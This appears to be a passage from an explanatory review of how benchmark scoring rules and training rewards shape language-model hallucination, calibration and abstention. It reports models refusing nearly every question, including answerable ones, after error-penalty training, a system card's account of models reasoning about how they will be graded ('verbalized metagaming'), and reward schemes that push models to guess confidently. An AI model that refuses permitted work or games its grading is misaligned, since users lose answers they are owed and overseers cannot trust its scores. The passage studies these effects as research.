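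Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. For example, a simpler rule would use the distance between p and c as the penalty instead of its square. The table shows the expected penalty under both rules for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

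If a benchmark scores a model by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), a model that is 60% sure gets its best expected score by claiming certainty, so the rule encourages overconfidence. The Brier score removes that incentive by squaring the difference, which makes 60% the best confidence to state, so it could also serve as a reward in training.

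Scoring stated confidence alone doesn't remove the incentive to give bad answers. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a model that is always wrong but always states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. A model free to choose its answer could give an absurd one, state 0% confidence and lose no points. A benchmark that scores confidence therefore has to reward correct answers as well.

### The Decision Score

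Artificial Analysis does this in version 2.1 of its Decision Index, current in November 2026, by subtracting the Brier score from accuracy. With the result rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the Decision Score for one question is

50(1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer.

The formula follows from the abstention-reward rule, under which a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. Suppose a user accepts the model's answer when p is above t and sends the question elsewhere otherwise. For thresholds below p, the user accepts the answer and the payoff is c. For thresholds above p, the payoff is t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 means adding two areas. The accepted part has width p and height c, which gives cp. The rest is the area under the line t between p and 1, which is (1 − p²)/2. The average payoff is therefore

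cp + (1 − p²)/2.

The published formula follows from expanding (p − c)² into p² − 2cp + c². Because c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, so 1 + c − (p − c)² simplifies to 1 − p² + 2cp. This is twice the average payoff, so multiplying it by 50 puts the score on the 100-point scale.

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 |
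| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Raising the stated probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 12 points if the answer is right and subtracts 28 if it is wrong. Like the Brier score, this score is proper. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 68 points if it states 60%, 63.5 if it states 90%, and 60 if it states 100%. When the stated probability is accurate, the expected score also rises with the chance of being right, so a model can no longer gain by giving an absurd answer.

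Kalai and colleagues' two extreme models both score 50, as would a model that declined every question. The equal scores are reasonable for the user the formula assumes, who would never accept an answer given at 0% confidence and so would never see whether it was right.

At the other extreme, a model that always claims certainty has a Decision Score equal to its accuracy. If it gets 40% of the questions right, it scores 40 and would do better to decline them all. Giving each answer 40% confidence would raise its score to 58 with no new knowledge. If the two models with nearly equal accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had each stated one level of confidence throughout, at the ceiling implied by its calibration error, the runner-up would score about 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about 48.

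Five of the index's six evaluations, which carry 85% of the weight, use this score. The largest, AA-Paperclip, requires 15 answers about each document, such as a résumé or an invoice, and scores them together as one decision.

The sixth evaluation, AA-Symmetry, tests whether the probabilities are stable. It repeats each question with the options moved or reworded, or with the question negated. If the model's preferred option changes, the item scores 0. Otherwise, the item loses points according to how far the probability moves, measured on a scale where a blind guess is 0 and certainty is 1. On a four-option question, an item loses a fifth of its score if the probability moves from 85% to 70%. A model can be consistently wrong and still do well, so AA-Symmetry complements the Decision Score but couldn't replace it.

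### Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline

HLE-MultiChoice v1.1, which has 15% of the index's weight, is one of the evaluations that use the Decision Score. It takes the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline. About 600 of the exam's 2,500 questions are multiple choice, but the set is smaller because some of those need an image.

Any probability that a model puts on "I don't know" lowers p. Suppose it gives 45% to option B, 30% to "I don't know" and 25% to the remaining options together. Then p is 0.45, and the model scores about 85 on the question if B is right and 40 if it isn't. If "I don't know" weren't an option and the model divided that 30% among the others in proportion, B would rise to 64%, and the score would be about 94 if B is right and 29 if it isn't.

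The "I don't know" option lets a model give all five answers less than a 20% chance, which is impossible when their probabilities must add up to 100%. In principle, a well-calibrated model shouldn't need the option. If exactly one of the five answers is right, the most probable one has at least a 20% chance, and stating that chance scores slightly more on average than declining. But the exam's makers picked multiple-choice questions on which models did worse than random guessing, often because a wrong option looked convincing, so the answer a model rates most likely may be right less than one time in five.

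The option also lets Artificial Analysis report a non-hallucination rate for these questions alongside accuracy. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives no credit for declining to answer on its own version of the exam.

### Where stated confidence falls short

A stated probability has a clear meaning when a model chooses from fixed options, as in the Decision Index, but its meaning is much less clear for a long answer. If a report contains twelve claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole report is correct is 54%, while the expected share of correct claims is 95%. Either number would be a defensible statement of confidence, but neither would show the reader which claim to check. People also tend to express doubt in phrases such as "I would guess". Scoring numerical confidence doesn't test the use of such phrases, and Kalai and colleagues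 suggest adapting existing benchmarks to cover them.

A confidence score stated after an answer may also have little influence on whether the model gives that answer. The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam asks for confidence after the answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models' stated confidence barely affected whether they abstained, even when they were instructed to use it. A model can therefore score well on calibration and still answer every question.

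Kalai and colleagues accept that after-the-fact confidence can be useful, but argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer, particularly from users who disregard warnings. A false answer at 10% confidence misleads a user who ignores the stated confidence as much as one at 90%. Software can withhold doubtful answers if the probabilities are good enough, and the Decision Score measures the value of those probabilities on the assumption that doubtful answers are withheld.

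## How scoring rules influence training and model selection

A scoring rule can change model behavior through selection and through training. Developers compare candidate models, training methods and data by benchmark scores and keep what scores best. They also use right-or-wrong checks as rewards during training, which changes the model directly. Some benchmarks, such as the GSM8K word problems, are used for both. Researchers can test the effect of training rewards with a controlled experiment on a small model, but most evidence about selection comes from what companies choose to publish.

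### The scores developers publish

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining. On another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 answered about 40% of the questions wrongly that month.

Factual recall is less prominent in the publicity for some newer models. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 has a table of 14 benchmarks in fields such as coding, cybersecurity, protein design and robotics. None of them tests short factual answers, and the table doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. For Humanity's Last Exam, it gives only the score with tools and omits the calibration error. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3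 and 100% on ExploitBench. At scores that high, the treatment of abstention hardly matters, because there are almost no items left on which the model could have abstained.

Longer documents sometimes report wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, does this for a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and "unsure" on 55.2%, so it was right on at most about a third. Accuracy alone would make the model look weak, although it had the lowest error rate in the comparison. Anthropic also used the net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

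Some published figures favour caution. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave responses with errors 30% less often than its predecessor on a set of real ChatGPT queries. A model could lower its error rate by declining more often, and that rate wouldn't measure how many useful answers the model had withheld.

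Accuracy doesn't always decide what a company releases. OpenAI released the small GPT-5 reasoning model even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, according to results that Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's system card. The newer model gave wrong answers 26% of the time, compared with 75% for o4-mini. Claude Fable 5 had the opposite profile in 2026. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for non-hallucination, and still led the benchmark's combined index. These examples are an imperfect guide to model selection, since a developer may choose between versions of a model using unpublished internal tests.

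### One model under two versions of an index

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index the day after it published results for a new model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on version 4.1.1, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) then announced version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. On that version, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol, ahead of Meta's best model, and second only to Fable 5.1.

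The models hadn't changed, so the difference came from the index. Credit for abstaining probably wasn't the main cause, because neither of the added tests clearly gives any, and Astra beat Sol on both, by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase and by 33.2% to 28.2% on GDP.pdf. AA-Omniscience may have contributed, because it is one of the private tests and Astra's hallucination rate on it was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. The announcement doesn't list AA-Omniscience's new weight.

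Abstention credit affected the earlier comparison between Astra and Sol. In version 4.1, the hallucination rate determined 4% of the index. If version 4.1.1 kept that weight, the fall in hallucination rate from 92% to 51% added about 1.6 points to Astra's score. Without those points, Astra would have trailed its predecessor instead of tying it.

Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight in its index to make the index harder for labs to game. The organization watches developers closely and evidently thinks they tune models to public benchmarks, which is some support for the selection route. But a lab could game a benchmark by training on its questions, which wouldn't make a model more likely to guess elsewhere.

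### A right-or-wrong check as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful uses of the method to improve reasoning had relied on a binary reward for correctness. This reward applies the same rule as binary grading during training.

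Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has the model answer each question several times. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a model gives one right answer, three wrong answers, and four replies of "I don't know" to the same question. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average is 0.125. The wrong answers and the abstentions are equally far below it, so training discourages both. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the average is −0.25. The abstentions, which still score 0, are now above it, so training encourages them.

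A model trained this way can learn to follow the scoring rule without being told what it is. Some models do reason about it, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied for each one. Their three-way reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. The last two columns of the table give their results in points per 100 questions, rescored with error penalties of 1 and 3.

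| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| Copying reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 | −97.2 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| Three-way, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| Three-way, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
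| Three-way, 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. The standard three-way reward halved the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so a developer who selected by accuracy would reject it. The binary-trained model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.18. On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that require several facts, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 11 points and the error rate by 58 points, so the break-even penalty is almost the same.

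Abstention rose with its reward, as the threshold arithmetic predicts. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) deliberately uses the reward for a special "stop" action to control how often a model gives up. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but judge this mainly by the net score, which uses the same points. At an error penalty of 3, the more generous reward for abstaining does better.

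Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence instead of abstaining. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. This is Artificial Analysis's Decision Score on a different scale. If a model has a chance p of being right and states it accurately, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so answers that are more likely to be right have a higher expected reward.

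Some other proper scores would fail here. The logarithmic score has no lower limit and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If it were added to the point for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by deliberately giving a false answer.

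Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. When trained with the binary reward, the model got 63.0% of the test questions right and had a calibration error (here, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.37. When trained with the Brier term, it got 62.1% right and had a calibration error of 0.03. On six other data sets, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before this training, 0.46 after training with the binary reward, and 0.21 after training with the Brier term.

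The binary-trained model's calibration error matches its share of wrong answers in both settings, as it would for a model that always reports complete certainty. Damani and colleagues asked that model for its confidence only after training, so training never rewarded it for expressing doubt. The comparison is good evidence that a reward can teach calibration, but weaker evidence that binary rewards destroy it. On HotpotQA, binary training lowered the calibration error from 0.53 because the model got more questions right.

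### Reasoning models without the right tool

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training also affects how a model handles tasks it should decline. They chose 296 software tools, wrote requests that only those tools could fulfil, and then withheld the tools. One request was for the current time in a particular village. They counted a reply as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or used an irrelevant one.

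With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests. After reinforcement learning on tasks that involved tools, in which it wrote out its reasoning before each action, it hallucinated on 90.2%. The rate also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K.

Ravikumar argues that because the GSM8K reward gives credit only for the right number, the model learns to always produce an answer, even when it should decline. Ravikumar also cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining across 20 data sets.

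One of Yin and colleagues' own experiments counts against that explanation. When they repeated the tool training with the same data and reward but no reasoning step, the hallucination rate reached only 41.4%. Reasoning can also raise the rate without further training. When Qwen3-8B had only an irrelevant tool, turning on its reasoning mode raised its hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

The reward may still have played a part. Without the reasoning step, the model's score on the training task rose from 0.22 to only 0.28, compared with 0.45 with it. Training that changed the model less could also have had smaller side effects. A run with reasoning and a reward for declining would have separated the two explanations better, but Yin and colleagues didn't try one.

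Training the model to prefer honest replies over invented ones lowered its hallucination rate from 90.2% to 55.8%, but it also lowered the score on the original task from 0.45 to 0.34. A developer who looked only at the task score would have discarded this fix.

### Penalties that stop a model from answering

Penalizing errors during training can make models abstain too often. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models learned to refuse nearly every question, including ones they could answer.

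Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty for an error is 4.5 points. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But if training mainly changes the model's general willingness to answer, the losses outweigh the gains and the model becomes less willing to answer either kind. With a penalty of 1 point, easy questions gain 0.8 and hard ones lose 0.6, so answering everything still gains points on average and training doesn't make the model less willing to answer.

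A model that has stopped answering is hard to train to answer again. Let s be the probability that it answers. The effect of the reward on the model's readiness to answer is proportional to s(1 − s), because a model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback on its answers. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on readiness to answer is also multiplied by s(1 − s), which becomes about 250 times smaller when s falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The penalty's effect also grows as the model moves away from its original readiness, but much more slowly than s(1 − s) shrinks, so both effects fade. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

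Three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B reproduced the collapse. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after about 6,000 more.

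GRPO can also change the effect of a developer's intended penalty, because it divides each reply's difference from the average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If one of 16 replies is wrong and the rest are abstentions, the wrong reply gets a training signal of −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are that rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the answer threshold moves to 0.5.

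Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training, rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. Their method resembles Damani and colleagues' but gives correctness twice the weight. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a model that nearly always fails gains little reward from a slight improvement. With the heavier weight, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. A separate program read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

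Other training with error penalties has not led to collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided it because its penalty was only 1 and its questions, especially with retrieved documents, may have made answering score higher on average than abstaining. This fits the Llama results in the table, where the untrained model had more right answers than wrong. It fits less well with the results without documents, where Qwen2.5-7B began with 30.6% of the CRAG test questions right and 48.1% wrong, yet still answered about a third of the questions after training. Moon's survey of earlier work mentions models that did well after training at high penalties, provided each model was trained for a single penalty.

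The collapse is therefore a risk of some training set-ups, not a general result of penalizing errors. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. They also made the model commit to answering or refusing in its first word, and haven't tested refusals in free-form text.

### How much hallucination to blame on benchmarks

In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but that accuracy-based scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. They call this one reason hallucination persists.

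The experiments support part of that account. Changing the reward can greatly change how often a model abstains, and selecting by accuracy would have ruled out several ways of reducing errors, including the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. But the experiments didn't cover companies' decisions, so they don't measure how often developers reject a more cautious model because it scores lower, or how much of today's hallucination would disappear if they stopped doing so.

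It is unclear whether scoring rules contributed to the recent fall in errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro at nearly the same accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra hallucinated much less than GPT-5.6 Sol while getting slightly more questions right. A leaderboard that ranked models only by accuracy would have given Google no reason to reduce Gemini's wrong answers. The developers may have responded to AA-Omniscience, which would support the view that scoring rules shape models. They may equally have responded to customer complaints, in which case the benchmarks mattered less.

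Binary rewards are also convenient because a program can easily check a number or run a test without human judgment, so developers might keep using them even if every leaderboard penalized errors. Ravikumar accepts that changing benchmarks would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

Hallucination also has causes that come before any scoring. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, with no labels to mark statements as true or false. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so when a particular date rarely appears in the text, the model tends to produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucination to this stage and use benchmarks to explain why later training fails to remove it.

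Later training can increase wrong answers even when no reward is involved. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce reference answers to CRAG questions without supplying documents. Its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9%. The researchers suggest that models trained to state facts they don't know learn to make things up. Training models to produce preferred replies may have a similar effect. In Moon's comparison of four families of open models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 percentage points higher after this training, though the comparison can't establish that the training caused the increase.

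If people prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance, companies also have a commercial reason to sell models that guess, whatever the benchmarks reward. The small GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA's questions, and a chatbot that declined to answer half of its users' questions might soon lose those users. However, SimpleQA's questions are unusually obscure, so the same model would decline far fewer everyday requests. Customers who act on the answers may also care more about errors than about refusals, and OpenAI evidently thought a lower error rate would help promote GPT-5.2.
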